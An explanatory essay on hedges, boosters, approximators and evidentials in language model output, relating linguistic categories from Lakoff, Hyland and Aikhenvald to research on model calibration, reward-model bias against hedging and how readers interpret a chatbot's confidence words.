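# Hedges, Boosters and Evidentials in Language Model Output

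## What epistemic markers are and what they could tell us about a model

An epistemic marker is a word or phrase that shows how sure a speaker is of a claim or where the claim comes from, such as "perhaps", "certainly", "I think" or "according to the report". Linguists developed their categories for these markers by studying people. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use the same words, and a reader who sees "it probably opened in 1931" has to decide how much to rely on that "probably".

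One invented sentence is enough to show the main kinds:

> I think the bridge is about 270 metres long; according to the city archive it probably opened in 1931, and it is certainly the oldest in the region.

| Words | Category | Effect on the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I think" | first-person epistemic verb | presents the length as the speaker's own opinion |
| "about" | approximator | loosens the figure, so that 268 metres would still fit |
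| "according to the city archive" | source attribution (a kind of evidential) | names where the date comes from |
| "probably" | hedge | lowers the speaker's commitment to the date |
| "certainly" | booster | raises the speaker's commitment to the claim about age |

The categories in the table overlap. "I think" and "about" are also hedges in the broad sense of words that weaken a claim. The "probably" in the middle could mean that the archive lists the date as uncertain or that the speaker is unsure of the archive.

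Much machine-learning work uses a coarser split. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) sorts markers into weakeners, which express uncertainty, and strengtheners, which express certainty. It lists both "I'm fairly confident it's" and "According to Wikipedia it's" as ways for a model to convey its confidence, although the second names a source rather than rating the model's own certainty. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) defines an epistemic marker more narrowly, as an expression of ambiguity, caution or indecisiveness, which, taken literally, excludes "certainly". Two papers that report on "epistemic markers" may therefore have counted different words.

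### Propositions, commitment and plain statements

Without its markers, the example claims that the bridge is 270 metres long, that it opened in 1931, and that it is the oldest in the region. Each of these claims is a proposition, the core content of a sentence, which can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* quotes the philosopher C. S. Peirce as saying that a proposition stays the same whether people affirm it, deny it, doubt it or put it as a question. A sentence can also contain a proposition that the speaker doesn't assert. Someone who says "if the bridge opened in 1931, it is older than the station" has not claimed that it opened in 1931.

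Linguists use "commitment" to mean how far a speaker vouches for a claim and how far others can hold the speaker to it. LibreTexts' *Assertion*, a textbook account, models each speaker as having a set of propositions that they have publicly presented as their beliefs. Asserting something adds it to the set. "Probably" and "certainly" change how strongly the speaker is committed to a proposition, while "about" changes the proposition itself. A speaker who says "about 270 metres" vouches for a length near 270 metres, and may do so without any doubt.

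*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how listeners respond to confident and hedged statements. A speaker who says "I am sure that the deadline is tomorrow" invites more scrutiny if the deadline turns out to be next week, and hedging is a way to avoid that scrutiny. Confident speakers persuade at first but lose credibility once listeners catch them in an error, while trust in hedged statements holds up better. People therefore have a reason to save "certainly" for the claims that deserve it. A language model in the middle of a conversation has no reputation to protect, so if its "certainly" is informative, that must be because of how developers trained it.

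A claim with no marker, such as "The bridge opened in 1931," is a plain statement. It is normally a full assertion, stronger than a guess or a conjecture, rather than a neutral baseline, and readers treat it that way. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States hard trivia questions about capital cities, along with the opening words of an AI system's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings with strengtheners. This matters because models also made plain statements by default. When the same researchers gave nine models multiple-choice questions in 2023 without asking for any expression of certainty, only about 5% of the answers contained a marker.

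### How a model comes to write these words

A language model begins as a program that predicts the next word in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. It learns "perhaps" like any other word, from the words that tend to surround it. Nothing in this step directly ties "perhaps" to the model's own chance of being right, but the model does pick up the habits of the text. Ulmer and colleagues counted markers and percentages in several kinds of writing and found that the mix depends heavily on genre. "100 percent" is unusually common in newspaper articles, where people are quoted as absolutely certain, while "50 percent" is more common in books and Reddit comments. Markers that were frequent in these texts also tended to be frequent in the answers of commercial models (rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53), although the researchers could not confirm that the models had trained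 on those texts.

Developers then train the model further, on sample instructions with good answers and on human preferences. In preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. This changes how the model uses markers. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 from before and after preference training and found that the models went from writing more weakeners than strengtheners to writing more strengtheners.

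In the preference data, weakeners appeared slightly more often in the texts people rejected (5.02%) than in those they chose (4.47%). People didn't seem to prefer confident language either, since strengtheners were, if anything, a little more common in rejected answers. A reward model trained on these data nonetheless gave very different average scores: 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for strengtheners and −1.86 for weakeners.

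Those models are old now, but newer ones show the same penalty. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including one that Zhou and colleagues had examined. Most of the others were close to the state of the art. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and left others direct. When both versions were wrong, a sensible reward model should score the hedged one higher, but all five scored the direct one higher. When the correct answer carried the hedge, the reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. The test phrase combines an admission of doubt with "I think", so we can't tell which of the two drew the penalty. How much of the bias reaches a finished chatbot also depends on the rest of the training. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model hedges exactly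 when it is unsure.

### Three things a marker may track

If a model writes "perhaps it opened in 1931", the "perhaps" might correlate with whether the answer is correct, how sure the model is internally, or how sure a reader takes the model to be. Studies of markers differ in which of these they measure, and sometimes use the same name for different ones.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of claims that turn out correct. In Ulmer and colleagues' example, a calibrated model is correct on about 45 of every 100 predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.45. Calibration can only be judged over many answers. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the reader tell its good answers from its bad ones. In preregistered tests, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language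 Models* (2026) found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, as people's does.

Internal confidence is the model's own degree of certainty, whatever its wording suggests. Researchers have to estimate it. Liu and Cohan ask a model the same question repeatedly and have another model check which of the new answers contradict the original sentence. If the model has written that a bridge opened in 1931, and 18 of 20 new answers are consistent with that while two give 1934, the estimate is 0.9. If the developer gives access to the model's probabilities, researchers can instead read off the probability assigned to its chosen answer. Neither method tests whether the answer is true. If the training text repeats a wrong date often enough, all 20 answers will agree on it, and the estimated confidence will be 1 even though the answer is wrong.

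The reader's confidence is a third quantity, and it depends on the wording alone, because chatbots don't normally display anything else. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives a made-up example in which the model assigns its chosen answer a probability of 0.46, a reader of its fluent explanation puts the chance that it is correct at 0.95, and the answer is wrong. Experiments with GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o found a similar gap by measuring how often a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was about 75 to 78% for the models' internal confidence and about 59 to 60% for people who had read the models' ordinary explanations, so most of the information in the internal confidence about which answers were right did not reach readers.

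Imagine a model that writes "perhaps" whenever it is 90% sure, and only then. Liu and Cohan point out that such a model would be using the word consistently, even though no person uses it that way. Anyone who knew the rule could tell the model's internal confidence from the word. Ordinary readers don't know the rule, and they don't even agree with each other on what such words mean. According to the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Suppose that readers of our imaginary model take "perhaps" to mean about 40%, and that 60 of every 100 answers containing the word are correct (the figures for this model are all invented).

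The confidence level assigned to this model's "perhaps" depends on how it is measured. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) defines a marker's confidence as the accuracy of the answers that contain it, which gives 60%. Liu and Cohan average the model's internal confidence over the sentences that contain the marker, which gives 90%. A survey of readers gives 40%. All three figures are correct, but a study that reported only one could make the model look reliable or very unreliable.

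The figures can also differ in a way that does readers less harm. Suppose the model's internal confidence is 40%, readers take "perhaps" to mean 40%, and 75% of the answers are correct. The wording conveys the model's confidence accurately, but that confidence is too low. Rewording the answers would not fix that. In the earlier case, rewording would help a good deal, though it would also pass on the model's overconfidence.

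### Why one number is not enough

The model could print a score, such as "confidence: 0.7", instead of using words. This works reasonably well for "it probably opened in 1931", since "probably" expresses a degree of doubt about a claim that is either true or false. The rest of the example sentence is harder to convert to a score.

A speaker who says "about 270 metres" is rounding, and need not be in doubt. A model could be 99% sure that the length lies between 265 and 275 metres but only 10% sure that it is exactly 270, so it is unclear which confidence it should report. Stating confidence as a number doesn't remove the ambiguity. Ulmer and colleagues note that people treat multiples of five as round, so that "a 65% chance of rain" is often an approximation, and that a figure from a machine can suggest a precision it does not have.

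People also hedge for social reasons. Someone who says "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" may be sure that you did. People hedge more when they speak to a manager or a teacher, and models do something similar when a prompt sets the scene. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models under different role-plays. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty either in words or in numbers, or not at all. When they played a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both forms. The questions were identical, so their difficulty cannot explain the extra hedging. This is weak evidence about ordinary use, though, because the prompts asked the models to play a part.

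For a claim marked "according to the city archive", a single score combines the question of whether the archive gives 1931 with the question of whether the archive is right. A model could be nearly certain of one and doubtful about the other. Unlike a score, the phrase also gives readers a place to check the claim, provided the archive exists and contains the record.

Most research on how models express uncertainty has nevertheless used numbers. Of the 53 publications since 2022 that Ulmer and colleagues surveyed, 61% used numerical expressions, and only 19% looked at markers that occur naturally in an answer, as they do in the bridge sentence.

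## Hedges, approximators and boosters: the linguistic categories and their fit to model text

The linguistic study of hedges also began with numbers, but they measured degrees of truth rather than confidence. In 1965 the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh proposed fuzzy sets, in which a thing can belong to a set to any degree between 0 and 1. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, used them to describe English. He argued that many ordinary concepts have vague edges, so a sentence such as "John is tall" can be true to a degree. He used the term hedges for words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy".

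### Degrees of truth

Lakoff's first evidence came from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider, who had asked people to rank creatures by how closely they matched the ideal of a bird. They produced a fairly stable order: robins, then eagles, then chickens, ducks and geese, then penguins and pelicans, with bats last. If being a bird were a yes-or-no matter, they should have balked at the task or answered at random. Lakoff inferred that "a penguin is a bird" is less true than "a robin is a bird". Some of the speakers he asked saw no difference between those two sentences. Even they must have been grading the animals, because they distinguished "a penguin is sort of a bird", which is true or nearly so, from "a robin is sort of a bird", which is false since a robin is unquestionably a bird.

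The ranking doesn't settle the matter, since a penguin could be fully a bird but a poor example of one. Height is a better case, because there is no point at which a man suddenly becomes tall. Lakoff recorded his own sense of how well "tall" and "very tall" fit American men of different heights. He also took formulas from Zadeh that turn the values for "tall" into values for "very tall" and "sort of tall". The last two columns apply those formulas to his numbers.

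| Height | "tall" | "very tall" (Lakoff's judgement) | "very tall" (formula) | "sort of tall" (formula) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5'3" (160 cm) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5'5" (165 cm) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 5'7" (170 cm) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| 5'9" (175 cm) | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 5'11" (180 cm) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 6'1" (185 cm) | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 6'3" (191 cm) | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

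The formula for "very" squares the value, so 0.8 becomes 0.64. But the square of 1 is 1, which makes a man of 6'3" fully very tall as soon as he is fully tall. Lakoff thought this was wrong. In his own judgement "very tall" reaches 1 only at 6'5", so "very" must also shift the whole curve towards greater heights. (His values are rough. For "very tall" at 5'11" his table has 0.5 and his text has 0.3.)

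"Sort of" fails at both ends of the scale. A man of 5'3" isn't sort of tall, and neither is a man of 6'3", who is just tall. If μ is the value for "tall", the formula is

sort of tall = min( INT(√μ), INT(√(1 − μ)) )

where INT(x) is 2x² for x up to 0.5 and 1 − 2(1 − x)² above that. The square roots raise the values for both "tall" and "not tall", INT pushes the results away from the middle, and the minimum keeps the lower one. At 5'11", μ is 0.8. The "tall" side is √0.8 ≈ 0.89, which INT turns into 0.98. The "not tall" side is √0.2 ≈ 0.45, which INT turns into 0.40, and that is the answer. "Sort of tall" therefore fits best at around 5'9" and fades in both directions.

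These values are degrees of truth, not probabilities. Someone can know that a man is exactly 5'11" and still find "tall" true of him only to degree 0.8. Degrees of truth also combine differently from probabilities. In Lakoff's example, a wall is red to degree 0.6, so "this wall is red or not red" is also true to degree 0.6, the larger of 0.6 and 0.4. If 0.6 were instead the chance that an unseen wall is red, "red or not red" would have a probability of 1. In another of his examples, "Approximately half of the prime numbers are of the form 4N + 1," the word "approximately" makes the sentence vague, but mathematicians have proved the result behind it. A language model could write that sentence with complete confidence, and a program that treated "approximately" as a sign of doubt would misinterpret it.

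"Technically" has even less to do with doubt. Lakoff judged that Richard Nixon was technically a Quaker but not strictly speaking one, because he met the criterion that defines a Quaker but lacked the religious and ethical views that Quakers typically hold. To capture this, Lakoff separated the definitional criteria for a category from the other important ones, which he called primary. The degree to which Nixon is "technically" a Quaker is the smaller of his score on the definition and 1 minus his score on the primary criteria. For "strictly speaking", it is the smaller of the two scores, with no subtraction. With invented scores of 1 on the definition and 0.2 on the primary criteria, Nixon is technically a Quaker to degree 0.8 and strictly speaking a Quaker to degree 0.2. A speaker uses either phrase to indicate which criteria to apply, and can do so while sure of the facts.

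Lakoff regarded these formulas as first approximations and showed that they ignore context. For example, whether a television set is "technically" a piece of furniture may depend on whether a removal company has a rule about it.

### What would make the sentence true?

Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, analysed talk among physicians in a large paediatric intensive-care unit. The physicians expressed a great deal of uncertainty about medical and technical matters as well as emotional and ethical ones. Lakoff's single category didn't fit all of their hedges. Viadrina's *Hedging*, an overview by Raija Markkanen and Hartmut Schröder, illustrates the problem with two sentences: "His feet were sort of blue" and "I think his feet were blue." "Sort of" changes the colour the speaker reports, while "I think" only makes the speaker less answerable for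 it.

*Hedging in Scientifically Oriented Discourse* (Varttala, 2001) sets out two types of approximator and two types of shield. Among approximators, adaptors stretch a term to cover an untypical case ("sort of blue"), and rounders mark a figure as inexact ("about 270 metres"). Plausibility shields, such as "I think" and "probably", express the speaker's own doubt, while attribution shields, such as "according to her estimates", assign responsibility for the claim to someone else.

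The test for telling an approximator from a shield is to ask whether the marker changes which facts would make the claim true. Here it is, applied to the sentence about the bridge ("I think the bridge is about 270 metres long; according to the city archive it probably opened in 1931, and it is certainly the oldest in the region"):

| Marker | Suppose that | Claim without the marker | Claim with the marker |
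| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "about" | the bridge measures 268 metres | false | true |
| "I think" | it measures 300 metres | false | still wrong about the length, though the speaker vouched for it less |
| "probably" | it opened in 1934 | false | still the wrong year, though the speaker vouched for it less |
| "according to the city archive" | it opened in 1934, but the archive has 1931 | false | still the wrong year, though the speaker can blame the archive |
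| "certainly" | an older bridge stands upriver | false | still false, and the speaker has more to answer for |

Only "about" changes whether the claim is true, so it is the only approximator. Like the shields, "certainly" affects only how far the speaker vouches for the claim, though it is not a hedge.

"Probably" is harder to classify than the table suggests. A speaker who turns out to be wrong about 1931 can reply, "I only said probably, and on the evidence I had, it was probable." If we accept that reply, the sentence was a true statement about the evidence, and "probably" was part of its content. Prince and colleagues count it as a shield because they treat the date as the claim being checked. "I think" and "according to" are difficult for the same reason, since each can introduce a true report of an opinion or a document. The test works once everyone agrees which claim they are checking,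 and for factual questions that is normally the fact itself, here the date, rather than the evidence for it.

Linguists have objected to the distinction on other grounds. John Skelton, whom both later surveys quote, thought it "sustainable only in the abstract". Varttala agrees, because speakers use approximators and shields for the same purposes. Someone who fears contradiction can say "about 270 metres" or "270 metres, I think", and either will make being wrong less embarrassing. The two also occur together. A law paper quoted in the University of Oxford's *Textual Example*, a page for students, includes the words "it might be that such cases are decided relatively less attitudinally" (roughly, less according to the judges' own attitudes). "Relatively" hedges the size of the difference, and "it might be that" hedges whether there is one. In their Viadrina overview, Markkanen and Schröder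 question whether the division has any benefit beyond reducing the amount of data to analyse.

The test is useful for marking answers written by models. Suppose the bridge is 268 metres long. "About 270 metres" is correct, but "I think it's exactly 270 metres" is wrong, although the model expressed some doubt. A researcher who treated both "about" and "I think" as expressions of low confidence would misjudge at least one of the answers. Skelton and Varttala are right that the test doesn't reveal why someone chose a marker, but it does determine what counts as a correct answer, which researchers have to decide before they can study calibration.

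### Boosters

The sociolinguist Janet Holmes studied hedges together with boosters. On her account, a hedge weakens the force of an utterance and a booster strengthens it, whatever the utterance is for. People boost compliments and insults as well as factual claims. In "that was really kind of you", for example, "really" makes the thanks warmer and has nothing to do with evidence.

Lakoff's list of hedges includes boosters such as "very", "really", "actually" and "literally", because he was interested in any word that adjusts how well a category fits, in either direction. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson kept this broad sense in their influential theory of politeness. Their definition of a hedge, which the Viadrina overview quotes, covers words that mark membership of a category as partial and words that mark it as more complete than one might expect. Most later writers use "hedge" only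 for words that weaken.

The test that separates approximators from shields also separates boosters that change a sentence's content from those that don't. "Very old" requires a greater age than "old", and "exactly 270 metres" rules out 268. "This reaction always produces heat" is false if the reaction fails to do so even once, whereas "this reaction produces heat" might still be true despite an exception. These markers strengthen the claim, which makes it more likely to be false given the same knowledge. "Certainly" and "definitely" leave the content unchanged. If a model adds "exactly" to its answers, we can check whether its figures are exact. Adding "certainly" doesn't change how often its answers are right, so we can check only whether the model reserves the word for answers that are more likely to be right.

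### How wide the class should be

Linguists have never agreed on which expressions count as hedges. The class began to grow in Lakoff's own paper, which reports Robin Lakoff's observation that "I suppose that Harry is coming" is a hedged assertion. In 1975 Bruce Fraser described "hedged performatives". A performative is a sentence that performs the act it names, as "I advise you to remain quiet" gives advice. Adding "must", as in "I must advise you to remain quiet", relieves the speaker of some responsibility for the advice. Yet Fraser didn't call "must" itself a hedge, and according to the Viadrina overview, in 1980 he still limited the term to expressions like "sort of" and "kind of".

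Axel Hübler and Peter Crompton defined hedges in almost the opposite way from Fraser, whose 1980 definition included "sort of" but not "I suppose." Hübler called "It's a bit cold in here" an understatement and kept "hedge" for sentences like "It is cold in Alaska, I suppose." Crompton, in a 1997 paper on academic writing, wanted the term to cover only language with which a writer explicitly signals a lack of commitment to a proposition. A definition like his includes "I suppose" but excludes "sort of."

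Françoise Salager-Meyer's classification includes both groups and adds several more, including if-clauses and compound hedges, which combine markers. *Quod licet Iovi* (2024) applied her scheme to 22 press-conference speeches by politicians in the United States. Approximators were the most frequent type, ahead of modal verbs such as "may", but Crompton's definition would have excluded approximators. Men hedged more than women, contrary to the study's hypothesis, though a count based on a different definition might not show this.

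Markkanen and Schröder give the widest definition, treating hedging as a strategy rather than a list of words. In scientific writing they include a writer's choice of pronouns, impersonal constructions and the passive voice. Another author they discuss counts even the "one" in "one solution is". They conclude in the Viadrina overview that no word is a hedge in itself and that nobody can draw up a definitive list. This is probably true of human conversation, but it leaves very little that a researcher could count in a hundred thousand model answers. A narrower class is better for counting, with approximators in a separate column because they indicate how close a figure is, whereas shields indicate how sure the speaker is. Calling both of them hedges does little harm if they are counted separately.

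### What hedges do for the people who write them

The most detailed account of why people hedge comes from the linguist Ken Hyland, who examined 26 research articles in cell and molecular biology, totalling about 75,000 words. Marta (2019) summarises his results in *Lexical Hedges in Written Academic Discourse*. Words such as "suggest", "probably" and "may" made up 85% of the hedging. The other 15% were remarks about limits, such as those of a method or of what the field knows. The most common hedging verbs were "indicate" and "suggest", while "think", "guess" and "reckon", which are common in conversation, didn't occur.

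Hyland found three purposes behind these hedges. Some make a statement more accurate. When a biologist writes that the synthesis of some proteins "decreases by approximately 60%", the adverb matches the precision of the measurement. Similarly, Varttala notes that "pickles can be viewed as vegetables" may be more accurate than "pickles are vegetables", because pickles don't quite fit the category. Other hedges protect the writer. "The model implies that" attributes the conclusion to the model, so no person has to retract it. Writers also use hedges to show respect for readers, by presenting a claim as something that colleagues may accept or reject.

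A single hedge often serves all of these purposes. "These results suggest that the enzyme is inactive" matches the strength of the evidence, spares the writer some embarrassment if a later experiment finds activity, and lets other biologists judge for themselves. We can't tell from the sentence alone how much each purpose contributed. Greg Myers argued that hedges in scientific articles have more to do with the relation between writer and readers than with the probability of a statement. In his view, hedges mark a claim as provisional until the field accepts it, and a claim without a hedge is probably not new. A scientist who is completely convinced of a discovery will therefore still write "suggest".

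Sometimes the connection between hedging and doubt is even weaker, or is reversed. Paul Simpson found that the literary critic F. R. Leavis, in one book, hedged uncontroversial statements and made controversial ones flatly, which drew attention away from the places where a reader might disagree. National habits also matter. According to the Viadrina overview, German academics hedge more than native English speakers, even when writing in English. Holmes found that women often used hedges to show solidarity with their listener. People also hedge to be tactful, as in a sentence Varttala discusses, "You made a kind of a mess of it, didn't you?", where the speaker has no doubt that the result was a mess.

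Hyland later included hedges in a wider scheme of metadiscourse, the parts of a text that guide readers through it or show the writer's attitude to its content and audience. The scheme in *Metadiscourse* (2005) has two main divisions. Interactive resources, which guide readers, include transitions ("therefore"), markers of structure ("to conclude"), pointers to other parts of the text ("see above"), explanations ("in other words") and evidentials ("according to X"). Interactional resources, which involve the reader or show the writer's stance, include hedges, boosters, attitude markers ("unfortunately"), mentions of the writer ("I", "we") and direct appeals to the reader ("note that"). In the sentence about the bridge, "probably" is therefore interactional and "according to the city archive" is interactive. The division into weakeners and strengtheners has no separate category for the attribution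 to the archive. Hyland's scheme does, but grouping the attribution with signposts like "to conclude" indicates little about how far readers should trust it.

### What changes when a model writes

The approximator in "about 270 metres" can come from a model that has the exact figure. If the model answers "268" whenever someone asks for the length to the nearest metre, "about 270" is ordinary rounding. The same phrase can also come from a model that has no figure. If someone asks that model for the length to the nearest metre twenty times, the answers might range from 190 to 340 metres, and "about" makes a guess look like a rounded measurement. Readers who see only "about 270 metres" cannot tell the two cases apart, and they are likely to assume rounding because that is what "about" normally means.

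People also use "about" to hide gaps in their knowledge, but the problem is easier to study in models because researchers can ask a model the same question repeatedly. They can also check the approximate answer. If a bridge is 340 metres long, "about 270" is false even on a generous reading. But a model's score will depend partly on the tolerance the researcher picks. With a 5% tolerance, "about 270" counts as correct for lengths from 256.5 to 283.5 metres, and with 10%, for lengths from 243 to 297.

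Adaptors such as "sort of" need different treatment. If a model writes that a virus is "sort of alive", asking for a more exact answer will not uncover a precise number behind the phrase. The phrase may be the best brief description of something that meets some criteria for life and not others, and a model could use it every time without any internal doubt.

Hedges are harder to interpret because a model can acquire the same word in several ways. In the answer "This medicine may upset your stomach," the "may" could reflect doubt, if the model gives conflicting answers when someone asks again. It could be politeness or habit from human text, since patient leaflets and doctors both use this wording. It could also be trained caution. If a developer rewarded careful wording in all medical answers, the model would write "may" even where its answers never vary. Finally, the sentence could be correctly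 reporting that the medicine upsets some people's stomachs and not others', in which case "may" doesn't hedge the claim.

One answer can't separate these explanations, but a series of answers can at least narrow them down:

- If "may" becomes rarer as repeated answers agree more closely, it carries some information about doubt.
- If it becomes more common when the user claims to be a professor, while the question stays the same, the model is responding to status. The role-play experiment by Ulmer and colleagues found a shift of this kind.
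- If it appears in nearly every medical answer and seldom in equally difficult questions about geography, trained caution or the habits of medical writing are the likely cause. Telling those two apart would require a comparison of the model before and after the relevant training.

The causes can also combine, as they do for Hyland's biologists. Training may both encourage and discourage hedging, for example when a developer wants caution on medical topics but the reward models penalize hedged answers. The cause of a missing hedge is therefore ambiguous too.

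Hyland's three purposes for hedging apply unevenly to models. A model's hedges can make its sentences more accurate if they depend on the evidence. They can also spare the reader's feelings, since "there may be a small mistake in your second line" is easier to take than "your second line is wrong". The third purpose, protecting the writer, fits less well. A chatbot has no career to damage, so if its caution protects anyone, it is mostly the company that runs it, which can face complaints and lawsuits. The company's exposure depends more on the topic than on the model's confidence in a particular claim. The extreme case is a notice under every answer saying that the chatbot can make mistakes. This resembles the biologists' remarks about the limits of their methods, but because it never varies, it can't help anyone decide which answer to check.

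A model can add a booster to a claim without having more evidence for it. It might write that a bridge "is certainly the oldest in the region" after a search through records of every local bridge, or just because "certainly" often comes before superlatives in the training text. When a user asks for a summary and a chatbot's answer opens with "Certainly!" or "Absolutely!", the booster signals willingness rather than confidence that a claim is true, much as Holmes's account would lead us to expect. A program that searches for "certainly" will match this use too.

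### What a human reader has to go on

The objection that human hedges are just as ambiguous has considerable merit. Varttala concedes that even an analyst who knows the situation well can often give only a subjective reading of a hedge's purpose, and Leavis's readers had no warning that his hedges were in the wrong places. It would be unfair to expect a model's "perhaps" to have one clear meaning when a biologist's doesn't.

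A chatbot's reader has less context for interpreting a hedge than a listener who knows the speaker. Lakoff imagines a sergeant saying "You might want to close that window, Private Snurg." The wording is tentative, but the private closes the window because he knows the sergeant's rank and the consequences of ignoring him. If a chatbot writes "You might want to see a doctor about that", the reader has no comparable knowledge of the speaker's position. The sentence could be a mild suggestion, a polite way of saying "go today", or a standard line that the model attaches to every question about symptoms.

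In conversation, tone of voice helps show how far a speaker is committed to a claim. The Viadrina overview records that John Lyons's definition of epistemic modality, the expression of this commitment, explicitly includes qualifications made through intonation and other vocal or bodily signals. A listener can learn more from a long pause before "probably" than from the word itself. Written text loses most of these signals, whether a person or a model wrote it.

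Accountability is a more lasting difference, since a colleague who says "certainly" and is wrong faces consequences that a model does not face during a conversation. The model's developers may face consequences and can respond by changing how it is trained, but this affects its use of "certainly" only indirectly and some time later.

People also learn what a particular person means by a word. After a few years of working with someone who says "probably" about everything, you stop hearing doubt in it. Regular users might learn a model's habits in the same way, but a new version or a different prompt can suddenly change them. An anonymous web page has no track record either, so the contrast is greatest between a chatbot and a person the reader knows. A model's usage is easier to measure than a colleague's, however, because a researcher can ask the model ten thousand questions and count how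 often its "probably" comes with a right answer.

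## Evidentials and source attributions: what counts as a model's source

Linguists call words that show how a speaker knows something, rather than how sure they are, evidentials. If a colleague gives you a date and says "I read it on the plaque," that is useful even if you don't know how sure they are when they say "probably." Evidentials are optional in English, but some languages require them.

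The linguist Aikhenvald (2004), in *Evidentiality*, drew on the grammars of more than 500 languages and estimated that about a quarter of the world's languages have grammatical markers for the source of information. One of these is Tariana, a language of north-western Brazil. A Tariana speaker who reports that José has played football has to choose among five verb endings, which Kittilä (2019), in *General knowledge as an evidential category*, illustrates with Aikhenvald's examples:

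| Verb | Type | How the speaker knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| di-manika-**ka** | visual | saw him play |
| di-manika-**mahka** | non-visual | heard the game |
| di-manika-**nihka** | inferred | worked it out from visible evidence, such as muddy boots |
| di-manika-**sika** | assumed | relied on existing knowledge, such as that he plays every Sunday |
| di-manika-**pidaka** | reported | heard about it from someone else |

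All five sentences make the same claim about José. Other languages have fewer endings and divide the possibilities differently. Some distinguish hearsay, which leaves the original speaker unnamed, from quotation, which names them (Aikhenvald, *Evidentials*, 2015). Kittilä's English equivalents are "they say that John is sick" for hearsay and "according to Lisa, John is sick" for quotation.

English uses words and phrases to indicate the source of information, but Aikhenvald reserves the term "evidential" for grammatical markers. Bednarek points out that research based on such a definition leaves out English almost completely. In a 1986 paper on English conversation and academic writing, Wallace Chafe used the term more broadly, to include adverbs, auxiliary verbs and idiomatic phrases, as well as expressions of how reliable the speaker considers the knowledge to be.

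Studies of English-language chatbots need Chafe's wider range of expressions, since English verbs have no ending for hearsay. Whether to include reliability is a separate question. According to Aikhenvald (2023), in *Speaking about knowledge*, evidentiality has no direct connection with whether a claim is true or reliable. Speakers can lie by choosing the wrong evidential. For example, someone who has only heard gossip about the football match but uses the visual ending misleads the listener, even if José did play.

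Listeners can also question the source of a claim without addressing the claim itself. In an exchange in Wanka Quechua, a language of Peru, one person says "They say you entered my house," using the ending for reported information. The other replies "WHO says that?!" and is told, with the ending for direct evidence, that lots of people saw it.

### Two meanings of "evidentiality"

Some research on text written by models uses "evidentiality" in a different sense. In *Taking a stance*, which compares essays by ChatGPT with essays by British students, Jiang and Hyland (2026) define it as the writer's stated commitment to the reliability of a claim, and they look for it in hedges and boosters. Aikhenvald puts degrees of certainty in a separate category, epistemic modality.

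In Hyland's metadiscourse scheme, "evidentials" are references to other texts, not the words that show evidentiality in his model of stance.

| Example | Source of information (Aikhenvald) | "Evidentiality" in the stance model (Jiang and Hyland) | "Evidentials" in Hyland's metadiscourse scheme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Perhaps it opened in 1931" | no | yes (hedge) | no |
| "It certainly opened in 1931" | no | yes (booster) | no |
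| "I saw it open in 1931" | yes (seeing) | no | no |
| "According to the archive, it opened in 1931" | yes (quotation) | no | yes |

A finding that a chatbot's answers are low in evidentiality could therefore mean that the chatbot rarely expresses certainty or doubt, or that it rarely indicates where its information comes from. A developer would need to know which, because adding "perhaps" to an answer doesn't help a reader who wants a reference. Jiang and Hyland quote the linguist Douglas Biber's definition of stance, which covers both how certain writers are and how they obtained their information. Their own three components (evidentiality, attitude and the writer's presence in the text) don't cover how writers obtained their information.

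Machine-learning researchers have mostly taken the word "evidential" from Aikhenvald's side. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) cites her book and applies the term to English phrases such as "I heard", "I saw" and "According to Wikipedia". It allows evidentials to express either certainty or uncertainty, and separately records whether a phrase cites a source ("Wikipedia says") or leaves it vague ("They said"). Recording the source is useful because a reader's confidence in "X says" should depend on what X is.

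### "Seems", "apparently" and "clearly"

Some linguists doubt that source and certainty can be separated. Frank Palmer argued in 1986 that speakers who present something as a deduction, hearsay or an appearance all decline to present it as fact. He thought it futile to try to decide whether a given system of markers expressed evidence or judgement. Zygmunt Frajzyngier found it "rather obvious" that different ways of acquiring knowledge correspond to different degrees of certainty, with seeing near the top and hearsay near the bottom.

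De Haan, in *Evidentiality and Epistemic Modality*, quotes both of them and disagrees. In Kashaya Pomo, a language of northern California, speakers present everything they mark with an evidential as certain and true. Aikhenvald contrasts Estonian, whose reported form suggests that the speaker doesn't vouch for the claim, with Shipibo-Konibo, a language of Peru, whose reported form has no such implication. Whether hearsay implies doubt thus depends on the language. English translations hide this difference, because "they say" sounds doubtful whether or not the original did.

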